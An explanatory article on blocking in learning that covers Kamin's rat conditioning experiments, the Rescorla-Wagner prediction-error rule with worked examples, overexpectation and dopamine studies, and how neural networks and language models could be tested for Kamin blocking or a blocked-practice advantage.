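# Blocking in Learning: Kamin's Effect, Blocked Practice, and Whether Neural Networks Show Either

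## Two effects that share the name blocking

Psychologists who study learning use the word "blocking" for two different findings. In Kamin blocking, named after the psychologist Leon Kamin, an animal or person that already knows one signal for an event learns little about a new signal that appears alongside the first. The blocking advantage is the finding that people learn some tasks better when they practise one kind of trial at a time than when the kinds are mixed.

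The names have separate origins. Eelen (2018) explained in *Classical Conditioning* that Kamin's term comes from the impression that earlier conditioning of one stimulus blocks the conditioning of another. In research on practice, a block is a run of similar trials. Researchers have since looked for both effects in artificial neural networks, where the shared word is confusing because an experimenter may train a network in blocks to test it for Kamin blocking.

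### Four foods and an allergy

*Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* (Thorwart and Livesey, 2016) explains Kamin's effect in people with an example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A volunteer reads what a fictitious Patient X has eaten, guesses whether an allergic reaction will follow, and then finds out. At first the patient eats apples and has a reaction each time. Later the patient eats apples with beans and has a reaction again. At the end the experimenter asks how likely beans alone are to cause the reaction.

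Each food is a *cue*, a stimulus that may come to predict something, and the allergic reaction is the *outcome*. By convention, capital letters stand for cues and a plus sign stands for the outcome, so A+ is a meal of apples followed by a reaction, and A− is a meal of apples without one. Cues presented together form a *compound*. Apples with beans is the compound AB, and the later meals in the example are AB+ trials.

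*Associative strength*, written V, is how strongly a cue has come to predict the outcome. Experimenters can't observe V directly, so they infer it from the learner's behavior, such as the rating a volunteer gives to beans or how much less a rat presses a bar for food when it hears a noise that has come before shocks.

*Prediction error* is the difference between the outcome that occurs and the outcome predicted by all the cues present. Most models give the outcome a value of 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not, and add up the strengths of the cues to get the prediction. Suppose apples have a strength of 0.9 and beans have a strength of 0 when someone first eats them together and then has the reaction. The prediction is 0.9, so the error is only 0.1. If both foods were unfamiliar, the error would be 1.

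Thorwart and Livesey's patient eats two such foods, carrots and dates. During the later meals, the volunteer also sees the patient react to them together (CD+), though neither has appeared before. Carrots and dates are *control cues* because each belongs to a compound whose other member had no earlier training. The volunteer has seen a reaction follow beans exactly as often as carrots. If the volunteer still rates beans lower, the difference is Kamin blocking, because it must come from what happened earlier with apples.

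The control cues need a partner because of *overshadowing*. A cue that is presented with another cue from the start tends to end up weaker than it would have been alone. Carrots eaten with dates may therefore get a lower rating than carrots eaten by themselves, even though nobody trained dates beforehand. If the experimenter had compared beans with a food the patient always ate by itself, a low rating for beans might come from overshadowing rather than from the earlier training with apples.

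### The two designs

Written out in letters, the experiments behind the two effects look deceptively alike.

| Design | Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamin's | Experimental | A+, then AB+ | B alone |
| Kamin's | Comparison | AB+ only | B alone |
| Practice schedule | Blocked | AAAABBBB | A and B |
| Practice schedule | Interleaved | ABBABAAB | A and B |

The letters A and B mean different things in the two halves of the table. In Kamin's design, they are cues that occur together. In the practice schedules, they are types of trial, each with its own stimuli and correct answers, and every trial belongs to only one type.

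Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, asked whether prior training with A would so engage an animal's attention that it failed to notice B when B was added. Weak responding to B at the test could not settle this alone, since B might simply be a poor signal. To check that animals could learn about B, Kamin needed a control group trained with A and B together but without the earlier training on A. The control animals responded to B, while rats with the earlier training showed almost no fear of it.

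A practice schedule needs two things to learn, so the volunteer now gets a second patient with different allergies. On a *blocked schedule*, the volunteer works through all of Patient X's meals and then all of Patient Y's. On an *interleaved schedule*, the same meals come in shuffled order. The experimenter then tests volunteers from both schedules on both patients. A higher score after the blocked schedule is a blocking advantage, and a higher score after the interleaved one is an *interleaving advantage*.

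Experiments differ in what they put into the blocks. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, analysed a task in which people decided whether to plant a tree in one of two gardens. The reward depended on the tree's leafiness in the north garden and on its branch density in the south garden. Each block used one garden, and therefore one rule. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, gave networks 16 examples from each of two categories, and the blocked schedule presented all the examples of one category before any of the other. Blocking by rule and blocking by category may not be the same manipulation, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

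Kamin blocking is a shortfall in what somebody learns about a single cue. A volunteer who shows it may have predicted every AB+ meal correctly, and the gap in knowledge appears only when the patient eats beans alone. The shortfall is perhaps sensible, since the beans added no new information. The blocking advantage is a gain in how well somebody learns an entire task or set of tasks.

A blocked schedule therefore does not by itself produce Kamin's effect. The effect requires A and B to occur together when A already predicts the outcome, which makes B redundant. If A+ trials come first and B+ trials follow, A is absent whenever B appears, so B is not redundant. Kamin tested this arrangement too, and rats that had first learned about a light alone then learned about a noise alone as fast as untrained rats did.

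Neither effect implies the other in a network. A network could learn little about a redundant cue and still do badly on a blocked schedule, because training on a second task had damaged its performance on the first. Another network might do best on a blocked schedule and still treat every cue in a compound alike. The two subjects overlap in the order of trials within Kamin's own design, where A+ comes before AB+. An experimenter can reverse the two phases or mix their trials to see whether Kamin blocking still occurs.

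### Learning in the weights and learning from context

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In *weight learning*, a training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the correct answer, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The change in a weight w is −η ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small number called the learning rate. After many steps the network gives better answers, and what it has learned stays in the weights when the examples are gone. Russin and colleagues call this in-weight learning and compare it to changes in the brain's synapses. Because successive tasks use many of the same weights, training on a later task can erase what the network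 learned from an earlier one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

A language model, a network trained to continue text, can also learn from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. In an example from Russin and colleagues, the input matches strawberry with red and banana with yellow, then gives plum without a colour. A capable model continues with purple. As the model processes "plum", a mechanism called attention draws in information from the earlier pairs, which changes the temporary activity from which the model computes its answer. The learning is lost when the pairs are removed from the input. However, the network acquires the ability to learn this way through weight learning, during long training on many varied tasks.

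The same experimental design can therefore take two forms. For weight learning, A+ and AB+ are successive phases of training, and each one changes the network. For in-context learning, they are successive parts of a single input to a trained network. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, made this distinction explicitly and applied conditioning theory only to the associations that an attention layer forms while reading its input, not to the slow training that gave the layer its weights. A result about one form is weak evidence about the other. The question of whether "neural networks show blocking" thus combines four questions, since each of the two effects might appear in either kind of learning.

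### What would count as reproducing each effect

The main difficulty in testing for Kamin blocking is choosing the comparison group. Kamin's comparison group skipped the first phase. As Maes, Boddez and colleagues explain in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, the experimental animals therefore receive more shocks in total, and may respond less to B simply because they have got used to shock. Other experimenters have given the comparison group the missing shocks without any signal. This tends to raise that group's responding at the test, perhaps because the animals come to fear the chamber itself, and the inflated baseline makes B look blocked in the experimental group.

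If the comparison group learns in the first phase that A is not followed by the outcome, A overshadows B less in the compound, and the group responds more to B than it would after plain compound training. The experimenter then cannot tell how much of the difference between the groups is Kamin blocking. Maes and colleagues prefer to train the comparison group on an unrelated cue. For example, the patient reacts to eggs in the first phase and to apples with beans in the second. Both groups then see the same number of outcomes, but differ in whether A predicted them in the first phase. Qiao used the same kind of control for attention layers.

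The direction has to be right as well. B must come out weaker than the control cue; it is not enough for B to be weaker than A, or weaker than a cue that had its trials to itself. Qiao expressed the size of the effect as a blocking index,

blocking index = 1 − (response to the blocked cue ÷ response to the control cue).

The index is 0 when prior training on A made no difference and 1 when it prevented all learning about B. With responses of 0.2 to the blocked cue and 0.8 to the control cue, the index is 0.75.

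A low response to B also isn't evidence of blocking unless there was learning about A and about the control cue. *Sex Differences in Cue Competition Effects With a Conditioned Taste Aversion Preparation*, a study of flavours that precede illness, counted a result as Kamin blocking only if animals drank more of B than of A and more of B than the comparison groups did. The comparison with A confirms that the animals had learned to avoid A. The control cue needs a similar check because, as Maes and colleagues pointed out, if the comparison group hardly responds to its cue, the experimental group has little room to respond less. A network that had learned nothing about any cue would fail both checks, however little it responded to B.

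The test must present B without A, and it should not teach the learner anything further. This is difficult with animals because a test trial without shock teaches them that B is harmless, so Kamin reported responses from the first test trial. With a network, the experimenter can freeze the weights or put each test item at the end of a fresh copy of the same input. Language models have already been trained on a good deal of text about apples and allergies, so made-up cues are safer for testing them.

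The blocking advantage should be measured against a group that gets the same trials, equally often, in mixed order. Scores during training are a poor guide. When the blocks are categories, as in the experiment by Russin and colleagues, the correct answer is the same on every trial of a block, and a learner can do very well by repeating it. The evidence has to come from a test after training that covers everything the learner practised. After AAAABBBB, testing only B would favour whatever came last, while testing only A would penalise the learner for the delay.

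Flesch and colleagues met these requirements for both people and networks. After either schedule, people took a test without feedback in which the two gardens came in random order. The networks were tested on both of their tasks with their weights frozen. Russin and colleagues tested their network on items left out of training, which separates learning a category from memorising its examples. The equivalent experiment for in-context learning keeps the weights frozen throughout and changes only the order of the examples in the input.

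Engineers have devised many ways to make networks forget less when they learn tasks one after another. A network improved in this way may do as well after blocked training as after mixed training. This is useful, but the network shows a blocking advantage only if it scores higher after blocked training.

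## Kamin's experiments with rats

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns to respond to a neutral signal because food or shock regularly follows it. According to the usual account, the signal and the food or shock need only occur close together in time for the animal to learn. In his experiments at McMaster University in Canada, Kamin asked whether this still holds when two signals occur together and an animal could learn about either one by itself.

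### Measuring fear by bar presses

Before any shocks, the rats learned to press a bar for food. Kamin kept them hungry, at 75 percent of their normal weight, and put each one in a dark chamber for two hours a day. Food pellets became available at irregular times, two and a half minutes apart on average, so a rat had to keep pressing to collect them. After five sessions each rat pressed at a steady rate, so any interruption was easy to see.

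Next, four times in each session, a cue came on for three minutes and a half-second shock followed immediately. The cue was an 80-decibel white noise, a diffuse light from a bulb above the chamber, or both. The rat could do nothing to prevent the shock. *Conditioning to the Elements of a Compound Stimulus* (Theodor, 1965), a thesis that Kamin supervised, describes a circuit that scrambled the current in the floor bars so that no rat could find a safe place to stand. Food remained available throughout, and Kamin took any drop in pressing during the cue as the sign of fear.

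The measure is the suppression ratio:

suppression ratio = presses during the cue ÷ (presses during the cue + presses in the three minutes before it).

Suppose a rat presses 60 times in the three minutes before the noise and 20 times during it. The ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 60) = 0.25. A rat that ignores the noise presses equally often in both periods and has a ratio of 0.5, while a rat that stops pressing during the noise has a ratio of 0. A lower ratio means stronger fear. After 16 trials with the noise, the typical rat had a ratio of about 0.02.

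### The four groups

In the main experiment, the noise was cue A and the light was cue B. A shock followed every training trial. After training, each rat received test trials with the light alone and no shock. The table gives each group's median ratio on the first test trial.

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, then compound | 16 noise trials | 8 compound trials | 0.45 |
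| Compound only | None | 8 compound trials | 0.05 |
| Compound, then noise | 8 compound trials | 16 noise trials | 0.25 |
| Never given the compound | 24 noise trials | None | 0.44 |

The rats in the compound-only group almost stopped pressing when the light came on, even though they had previously seen it only with a loud noise. Ordinary overshadowing by the noise therefore can't explain the 0.45 in the first row.

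However, the compound-only rats had received 8 shocks and the noise-first rats 24. The compound-first group controls for that difference, because its rats had exactly the same trials as the noise-first rats in the opposite order. They were clearly more afraid of the light than the noise-first rats, even though they were tested four days after their last compound trial and the noise-first rats were tested straight after theirs. Kamin thought this delay explained why the compound-first rats were less afraid than the compound-only rats.

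The noise-first rats had already received 16 shocks when they first saw the light, and this might also explain the result. Eelen noted that a run of earlier shocks can slow later learning about a signal for shock. But earlier shocks did not slow learning when Kamin trained the two cues separately, one after the other.

The group that never had the compound was seeing the light for the first time. Its ratio was slightly below 0.5 because any new light disturbs pressing a little. The noise-first rats' ratio was within 0.01 of that, even though a shock had followed the light on eight trials.

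In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, a paper for an April 1967 symposium, Kamin repeated the four-group experiment with the cues exchanged. Early training with the light now prevented learning about the noise, so the effect was not specific to lights. Kamin also varied the number of trials. With only 4 noise trials before the compound, the ratio to the light was 0.26, about midway between the ratios for 0 and 16 trials. Tripling the compound trials to 24 left the ratio unchanged at 0.45.

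Blocking depended on how much the rat feared the noise when compound training began. Kamin gave one group 4 noise trials with shock and then 12 without, which removed nearly all the fear. These rats then learned to fear the light roughly as well as the compound-only group. Another group had the 12 shock-free noise trials after compound training instead, and these rats showed no fear of the light.

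The effect still appeared with shorter cues and stronger shocks, and when the first cue was a background noise switching off. In the same laboratory, H. M. Jenkins got very similar results from pigeons working for food. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) describes another experiment in which pigeons first learned with either tilted lines or sounds, and the experimenters then added colours. Both kinds of earlier training reduced learning about the colours. *Serial Compounds and Trace Conditioning Procedures in the Kamin Blocking Paradigm* (Kohler, 1979) reports the effect in rats when a two-second tone and a two-second light ended about a minute before the shock, and even when the two cues came one after the other. The effect therefore occurs in more than one species and with more than one way of measuring fear, though Maes and colleagues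 later failed to find it in 15 experiments with rats and mice.

### Whether the rats noticed the light

Kamin tested the original idea, that the noise kept rats from noticing the light, by training two groups with the noise until both had a ratio of 0.02 and then stopping the shocks. One group kept hearing the noise alone, while the other got the noise with the light. The light gave the second group useful information because it marked the trials as safe.

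On the second trial without shock, the ratio was 0.31 for the rats that saw the light and 0.02 for the others, so a single safe trial had been enough for the first group to tell the compound from the noise. After eight such trials, Kamin took the light away, and the first group's ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.17. These rats had learned that the compound was safe but still feared the noise by itself.

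Rats in this experiment almost certainly noticed the light, but they may not have noticed it in the original design, where a shock followed the compound. Kamin therefore looked at the first compound trial, when the light had just come on and the rat could not yet know how the trial would end. He pooled all 153 rats that had already had 16 noise trials. Their median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 on the first compound trial. The ratio rose in 106 rats, fell in 17, and stayed the same in 30. The light had made the rats slightly less afraid, so they must have noticed it. Kamin called this observation "clearly fatal" to the original idea.

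The effect is small, however. Kohler pointed out that Kamin needed 153 rats to make it statistically significant. In one of Kohler's own experiments, fear dropped only when the light came after the tone, not when the two came on together.

Kamin used a more sensitive test to find out what the rats had learned from that first trial. Instead of presenting the light once without shock, he paired it with shock four times and measured how quickly fear developed. Rats that had been through eight compound trials learned faster than rats that had never seen the light. Their median ratio over the four trials was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for the rats new to the light. A third group had one compound trial followed by seven more noise trials, and its ratio was also 0.28. The rats therefore seem to have learned a little about the light on the first compound trial and nothing this test could detect on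 the next seven.

Attention could still explain those seven trials. Perhaps the rat learned from the shock at the end of the first trial that the light was redundant, and some filter in its brain then shut the light out. One of Kamin's experiments seemed to show such a filter. Rats trained with the noise went on to a second phase in which the light came on for three minutes before each shock. If a burst of noise covered the last five seconds of the light, they learned about the light as slowly as rats for which the light went off five seconds early. A burst at the start of the light did not slow learning, and neither did a burst at the end if the rats had no earlier training with the noise. Kamin wrote that it was as if the rat could not see the light while the noise was on. But the burst also signaled that a shock was imminent, so the experiment cannot establish whether the rats learned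 slowly because they failed to see the light or because they already expected the shock.

### Making the shock surprising

Kamin came to favour the second possibility partly because of an experiment designed to support the first. If cues compete for attention, a quiet noise should compete less strongly than a loud one. Theodor trained 56 rats with noises of 50, 60 or 80 decibels and, as predicted, the rats learned less about the light when the noise was louder. Kamin reported ratios to the light of 0.21, 0.34 and 0.42 respectively.

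But the quiet noise had also frightened the rats less by the end of its own 16 trials. Among the rats trained with it, those that pressed more during the early compound trials were later more afraid of the light (a rank correlation of −0.58, negative because a low test ratio means more fear). These rats had apparently not been sure that a shock was coming. If so, the loudness of the noise mattered because it affected how strongly the rats expected the shock.

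Kamin then gave one group 16 noise trials with the usual 1-milliampere shock, followed by 8 compound trials with a 4-milliampere shock. This group's ratio to the light was 0.14, compared with 0.45 when the shock stayed at 1 milliampere throughout. Rats might learn more about any signal when the shock is stronger, so Kamin gave another group the 4-milliampere shock in both phases. That group's ratio was 0.36, not significantly different from 0.45. The change in the shock had restored learning about the light, which researchers now call *unblocking*.

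Kamin also surprised the rats by keeping the usual shock and adding an unexpected second one five seconds later on the compound trials. This too restored learning about the light. Two shocks in quick succession might act like one stronger shock, so Kamin tested this possibility with untrained rats. They learned faster with a 4-milliampere shock than with a 1-milliampere shock, but adding the second shock did not speed up their learning at all.

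The experiment did not show whether the extra shock made the rat review what had just happened, including the light, or made it more alert on the next compound trial. Kamin suggested giving a single compound trial with a single extra shock, so that there would be no later trial for the alertness to affect.

Later experimenters obtained unblocking by giving animals less reward than they expected. In *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem produced by a surprising reduction*, cutting the reward at the start of compound training weakened Kamin blocking. In *Enhanced unblocking from sustained post-trial surprise*, Haselgrove, Tam and Jones trained rats to expect food and then a second delivery after the trial. Omitting the second delivery in the compound phase restored learning about the added cue. Their design ruled out the possibility that the rats had treated the compound as a new stimulus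 or had linked the two cues to each other. These results are the better evidence that surprise itself matters, because less food can hardly work by being a stronger outcome.

### The argument against mere pairing

The experiments bear on the standard account through a short argument:

1. The rats perceived the light.
2. A shock followed the light on every compound trial.
3. The rats did not learn to fear the light.
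4. Therefore, pairing a cue with an outcome in time is not sufficient for learning.

The second premise is documented, and the compound-only group showed that this many pairings would normally be enough for learning. The third is too strong as stated, because rats learned a small amount on the first compound trial. It is safer to say that seven further pairings added nothing, which is all the argument needs. A rat's behavior also may not show everything it learned, and some later theories hold that the rats learned about the light but did not show it.

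Kamin's evidence for the first premise covers only the first compound trial. A defender of the standard account could therefore say that pairing is sufficient whenever the animal perceives the cue, and that the rats stopped perceiving the light from the second trial on. Kamin admitted that even the result with the stronger shock does not refute this, since that shock would have shown the rats on the first compound trial that the light was not redundant, and they might have kept perceiving it. But if the rats did stop perceiving the light when the shock stayed the same, they did so because the shock was already predictable, so the animal's expectations still determine which pairings produce learning. Eelen further concluded that even a perfect correlation is not always enough for learning, since the light was perfectly correlated with the shock from the first compound trial onward.

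The compound trials may themselves have affected what rats learned. In *Previous blocking trials impede learning about the added CS*, Rodríguez, Alonso and Lombas (2006) trained rats with the first cue, gave them ordinary compound trials, and then made the shock stronger. The ordinary compound trials slowed later learning about the added cue, which suggests that the rats had learned to disregard it.

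### Kamin's conclusion about surprise

Kamin's final explanation concerned the shock rather than the light. The rat may perceive the light well, but a connection between the light and the shock grows only if the shock provokes some "mental work", which happens only when the shock is unexpected. Kamin guessed that a surprising shock makes the animal search its memory of the last few moments and connect whatever it finds there with the shock. In Pearce and Hall's (1980) summary, an outcome is ineffective while a cue that fully predicts it is present.

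The rat learns a little on the first compound trial because the new light makes it less certain of the shock. After that, the rat fully expects the shock and stops learning, unless the experimenter changes the shock.

It also explains why rats can fail to learn about a useful cue. Kamin trained rats with the noise, then alternated trials of the compound with shock and the noise without shock. Only the light now distinguished the trials with shock from those without. Rats without the earlier noise training learned to fear the light on this schedule, with a ratio of 0.13, but the rats with that training learned nothing about it. They continued to fear the noise on every trial, so the shocks were presumably no surprise. It is less clear why the missing shocks did not weaken their expectation sooner.

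Kamin conceded that his surprise explanation was circular. The only sign that a shock surprised a rat was that the rat had not fully stopped pressing the lever beforehand, and Kamin chose this sign after seeing which rats learned. He thought it "highly doubtful" that the explanation would survive sustained testing. It also lacked a way to calculate, before a trial, how surprising the outcome would be and how much learning should follow. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner supplied one in 1972.

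## Prediction error as the explanation

Rescorla and Wagner's rule is a formula for the change in a cue's strength on a single trial. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, traced its use well beyond animal learning, in work on how people judge correlations and even on colour aftereffects. For any cue X that is present on the trial, the rule is

ΔV_X = α_X β (λ − ΣV).

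Here ΔV_X is the change in the associative strength of X. α_X is the salience of the cue, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a loud noise than for a quiet one, and β is a similar number for the outcome. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and is 0 on trials without the outcome. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, including X. The part in brackets is therefore the prediction error, and α and β set how much of it the animal corrects on one trial. The strength of an absent cue does not change.

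The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which engineers know as the delta rule, sums the strengths of all the cues present to compute one error that they share. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for simulating conditioning, contrasts the rule with formulas that Hull published in 1943 and Bush and Mosteller in 1951. In those formulas, the error for a cue depended only on that cue's own strength, so a volunteer would learn about beans at the same rate whatever they already knew about apples.

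### Kamin's design in numbers

Suppose α times β is 0.3 for every cue and λ is 1. On the first A+ trial the error is 1, so A gains 0.3. On the second the error is 0.7, so A gains 0.21 and reaches 0.51. Each trial removes 30 percent of the remaining error, so after eight trials the error is 0.7^8, or about 0.058, and A has a strength of about 0.942.

When compound training begins, B has no strength, so the prediction on the first AB+ trial is still 0.942, and A and B each gain 0.3 × 0.058 = 0.017. Because both cues gain strength, each trial removes 60 percent of the error. A and B split the initial error of 0.058 equally, so B can never gain more than about 0.029. In the control group, neither cue has any strength when compound training starts, so the error begins at 1 and each cue can reach 0.5.

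| AB+ trials so far | Strength of B after eight A+ trials | Strength of the control cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.468 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.500 |

In every row, B has 0.058 times the strength of the control cue. The two groups differ only in their starting error, and every later gain is proportional to that error. The proportion blocked is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.3)^8 = 0.942, however many compound trials the animal has. Here 0.3 is the learning rate and 8 is the number of first-phase trials. Qiao proved that the formula holds for any values of both.

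This agrees with Kamin's finding that rats feared the light no more after 24 compound trials than after 8. Shortening the first phase, however, should weaken blocking. Four A+ trials leave an error of 0.24, which lowers the proportion blocked to 0.76, and Kamin's rats that had only four noise trials did learn something about the light. The rule also predicts that 60 percent of B's small gain comes on the first compound trial, the only one on which Kamin could detect any learning.

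Experimenters can test the predicted order of the groups but not the exact numbers, because nobody can measure α, β or λ directly and the rule does not specify how a given strength turns into bar presses.

If each cue had its own error, as in the older formulas, B would reach 0.942 after eight compound trials in both groups, and there would be neither Kamin blocking nor overshadowing. With the shared error, B levels off at 0.5 in the control group, although it would have approached 1 if trained alone.

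Salience affects the result in two ways. Suppose A is a quiet noise with a learning rate of 0.1, while B keeps its rate of 0.3. After eight trials A reaches only 0.57, which leaves more error for the compound phase. Three quarters of that error then goes to B because it is the more salient cue, and B ends at 0.32. Rats in Theodor's experiment also learned more about the light when the noise was quiet.

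### Why a stronger outcome restores learning

If the outcome doubles in the second phase, λ rises from 1 to 2. A still predicts 0.942, so the error on the first compound trial is 1.058 instead of 0.058. B gains 0.317 on that trial and eventually reaches 0.529, slightly more than the 0.5 that a control cue reaches with the ordinary outcome.

If the outcome is twice as large from the beginning, A reaches 1.885 in the first phase, leaving an error of only 0.115, so B gains at most 0.058. Learning about B therefore depends on the change in the outcome and hardly at all on its size. Kamin's rats showed the same pattern with the stronger shock.

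The rule also explains the results from the rats that heard the noise without shock before compound training. Without shock, λ is 0, so the error is negative and A loses strength. When B is then added, the shock is surprising again.

### Overexpectation

Rescorla and Wagner knew Kamin's results when they built their rule, so the rule's ability to explain those results is weak evidence for it. A better test is whether the rule correctly predicts a result that nobody would expect without it.

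If A and B are trained separately for eight trials each, both reach a strength of 0.942. If they are then presented together, followed by the same single outcome, their combined prediction is 1.885. λ is still 1, so the error is −0.885. Both cues lose 0.265 on the first compound trial and keep falling toward 0.5. An animal should therefore respond less to each cue after the compound trials, even though the outcome occurred on every one. Researchers call this *overexpectation*.

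Rescorla reported the effect in 1970, two years before the rule appeared in print. Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, nevertheless counts it among the findings that such theories predicted before anyone observed them. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) list five demonstrations and one contrary report from 1974. In Lattal and Nakajima's *Overexpectation in appetitive pavlovian and instrumental conditioning*, rats received food after the compound. They then put their heads into the food tray less often during one of its cues than during a rewarded cue that had never been in a compound.

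*Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (Sanderson, Austen and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of the experiment with an unusually careful control. The experimenters trained 32 mice with four cues (sounds and lights). Sucrose pellets followed three of the cues but never the fourth. The experimenters then combined two of the rewarded cues into one compound, and the third rewarded cue and the unrewarded cue into another. A single pellet followed each compound.

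The first compound should make a mouse expect too much food, while the second should not. In the first session the mice searched the food tray more during the first compound than during the second, but by the third session they no longer did. When the experimenters later presented single cues, the mice searched less during a cue from the first compound than during the rewarded cue from the second (F(1,30) = 19.56, p < 0.001). The cue from the second compound had also been through compound training, so the change from single cues to compounds cannot by itself explain the difference.

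The never-rewarded cue might have affected the result by becoming a signal for no food, with a negative strength. Its presence would then have lowered the prediction for the second compound and raised the strength of the comparison cue. To rule this out, Sanderson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new cue in that role, and the mice still responded less to the cue from the first compound.

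The same experiments also exposed a weakness in the rule. For half of the first 32 mice, the two cues that later formed the overexpected compound lasted half as long and brought a pellet on only half of their trials. These mice received as many pellets per second of cue as the others but fewer per trial. Because the rule works trial by trial, each of these cues should have predicted less than a full pellet, and the overexpectation should have shrunk or disappeared, but it was about the same size in both groups. The mice's behavior during a cue seems to have depended on the rate of reward over time, which the rule does not represent.

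### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

If animals learn from prediction errors, something in the brain should track them. The leading candidates are midbrain neurons that release dopamine. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes experiments from the 1990s in which most of these neurons in monkeys fired faster after an unexpected reward, did not react to a fully expected one, and fired more slowly when an expected reward did not arrive.

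The neurons also come to fire at a cue that predicts reward. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot explain this because it treats a trial as a single moment. Temporal difference learning, an extension of the rule from the 1980s, recalculates the prediction from moment to moment. An unexpected cue that predicts juice raises the prediction, which produces a positive error as soon as the cue appears.

In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) recorded from single dopamine neurons while two monkeys went through a version of Kamin's design. At first, fruit juice followed one picture and nothing followed another. The experimenters then added a new picture to each and gave juice after both pairs. The new picture added to the juice picture was the blocked cue, and the other new picture was the control cue.

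In tests without juice, the monkeys licked the spout for a median of 323 milliseconds after the control cue and 0 milliseconds after the blocked cue. Eye recordings showed that they had looked at both.

The contrast is probably larger than Kamin's own design would have produced, because the control cue's partner kept appearing without juice between the compound trials. Under the rule, the control cue can then approach a strength of 1 instead of stopping at 0.5. Maes and colleagues objected to this kind of control.

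The neurons responded much as the monkeys did. Of the 85 neurons tested with both added pictures, 39 responded only to the control cue and none only to the blocked cue. Another 16 responded to both, but 13 of these had also responded to the no-juice picture before juice ever followed it, which suggests they were reacting to any picture that resembled a rewarded one.

The neurons' responses to the juice itself test the rule more directly. Early in compound training, juice activated 19 of 38 neurons when it followed the control pair, but only 9 of them when it followed the blocked pair. When the experimenters withheld the juice after training, firing dropped in 30 of the 85 neurons after the control cue and in only one after the blocked cue, as it should if the monkeys expected no juice after the blocked cue. A surprise delivery of juice after the blocked cue activated all three neurons tested.

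The firing thus rose when there was more reward than expected and fell when there was less. Waelti and colleagues thought this fit the signed error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, λ − ΣV, better than the unsigned error used in some attention theories, which is the same for a shortfall and an excess of equal size.

### Stimulating dopamine neurons in rats

Recordings like these do not show whether dopamine causes learning. The neurons could be registering an error that another part of the brain uses. According to the review *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, experimenters could not control dopamine neurons precisely enough to find out until they had optogenetics, a technique that makes selected neurons respond to light.

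Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, first showed ordinary Kamin blocking. Over about two weeks, rats learned that they could get sucrose from a port while a sound played. Control rats were trained with a different sound. For the next four days, a flashing light came on with the first sound for both groups, and sucrose was still available. When the light was presented alone a day after the last session with both, the control rats spent more time at the port than the others.

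In the next experiment, every rat received the blocking treatment. In one group, a laser activated dopamine neurons for one second whenever sucrose arrived during compound training. If rats fail to learn about a redundant light because the dopamine response is missing, supplying that response should make them learn. A second group received the same stimulation between trials. In a third group, the laser flashed when sucrose arrived, but the neurons lacked the protein that would have made them respond to the laser.

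On the first test trial, the rats stimulated during sucrose responded to the light more than either other group did. The timing mattered, since stimulation between trials had no such effect.

The result is famous but a little fragile. Over all three test trials, the difference between the groups was only a trend (p = 0.055). The earlier experiment had shown the opposite pattern, with Kamin blocking clear over three trials but not on the first. The stimulation experiment also had no group without the blocking treatment, so it cannot show how much of the lost learning came back. It did replicate a pilot experiment.

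Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether the laser made the sucrose more enjoyable. If it had, the reward would have been larger than expected, as in Kamin's experiment with the stronger shock, and the rats would have learned from the ordinary error this produced. The researchers gave other rats two flavors of sucrose and stimulated their dopamine neurons while they drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavor.

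Further tests made the prediction error negative. After rats had learned that a sound meant sucrose, the experimenters replaced the sucrose with water or gave nothing. Rats normally lose interest quickly, but those that received stimulation when sucrose was due kept going to the port for longer, although less than before. When the experimenters had given nothing, the difference was still there the next day, with the laser off. This would follow from the rule if the stimulation added a positive quantity to the negative error and cancelled part of it. These tests found larger effects than the blocking experiment and are perhaps stronger evidence.

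### Whether dopamine signals value

Associative strength is a single number. The corresponding quantity in temporal difference learning is *value*, the amount of future reward the animal expects. If a burst of dopamine signals an error in value, it should only make the preceding cue more valuable. The rats in the blocking experiment might have learned that the light was good or that it meant sucrose, and the time they spent at the port doesn't show which.

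*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments that tested whether dopamine transients give cues value or help animals learn which events follow which. The experimenters activated dopamine neurons while rats learned associations between events, both with and without reward. The rats associated each cue with the particular event that followed it, even when that event was worth nothing to them, but the cues themselves did not gain value.

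Dudhabhate and Costa collect many other results that do not fit a simple error in value. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another that the animal likes equally well. Dopamine release in one brain region rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and many do not signal reward errors. Even in the early recordings from monkeys, only 55 to 80 percent of neurons fitted the pattern.

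A modified version of temporal difference learning can explain some of these results. The climbing release, for example, follows if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Learning without any reward is harder to explain. One proposal is that dopamine still signals prediction errors, but about many features of an event besides its value. Other proposals are that dopamine instead signals how striking an event is, or helps the animal work out what caused it.

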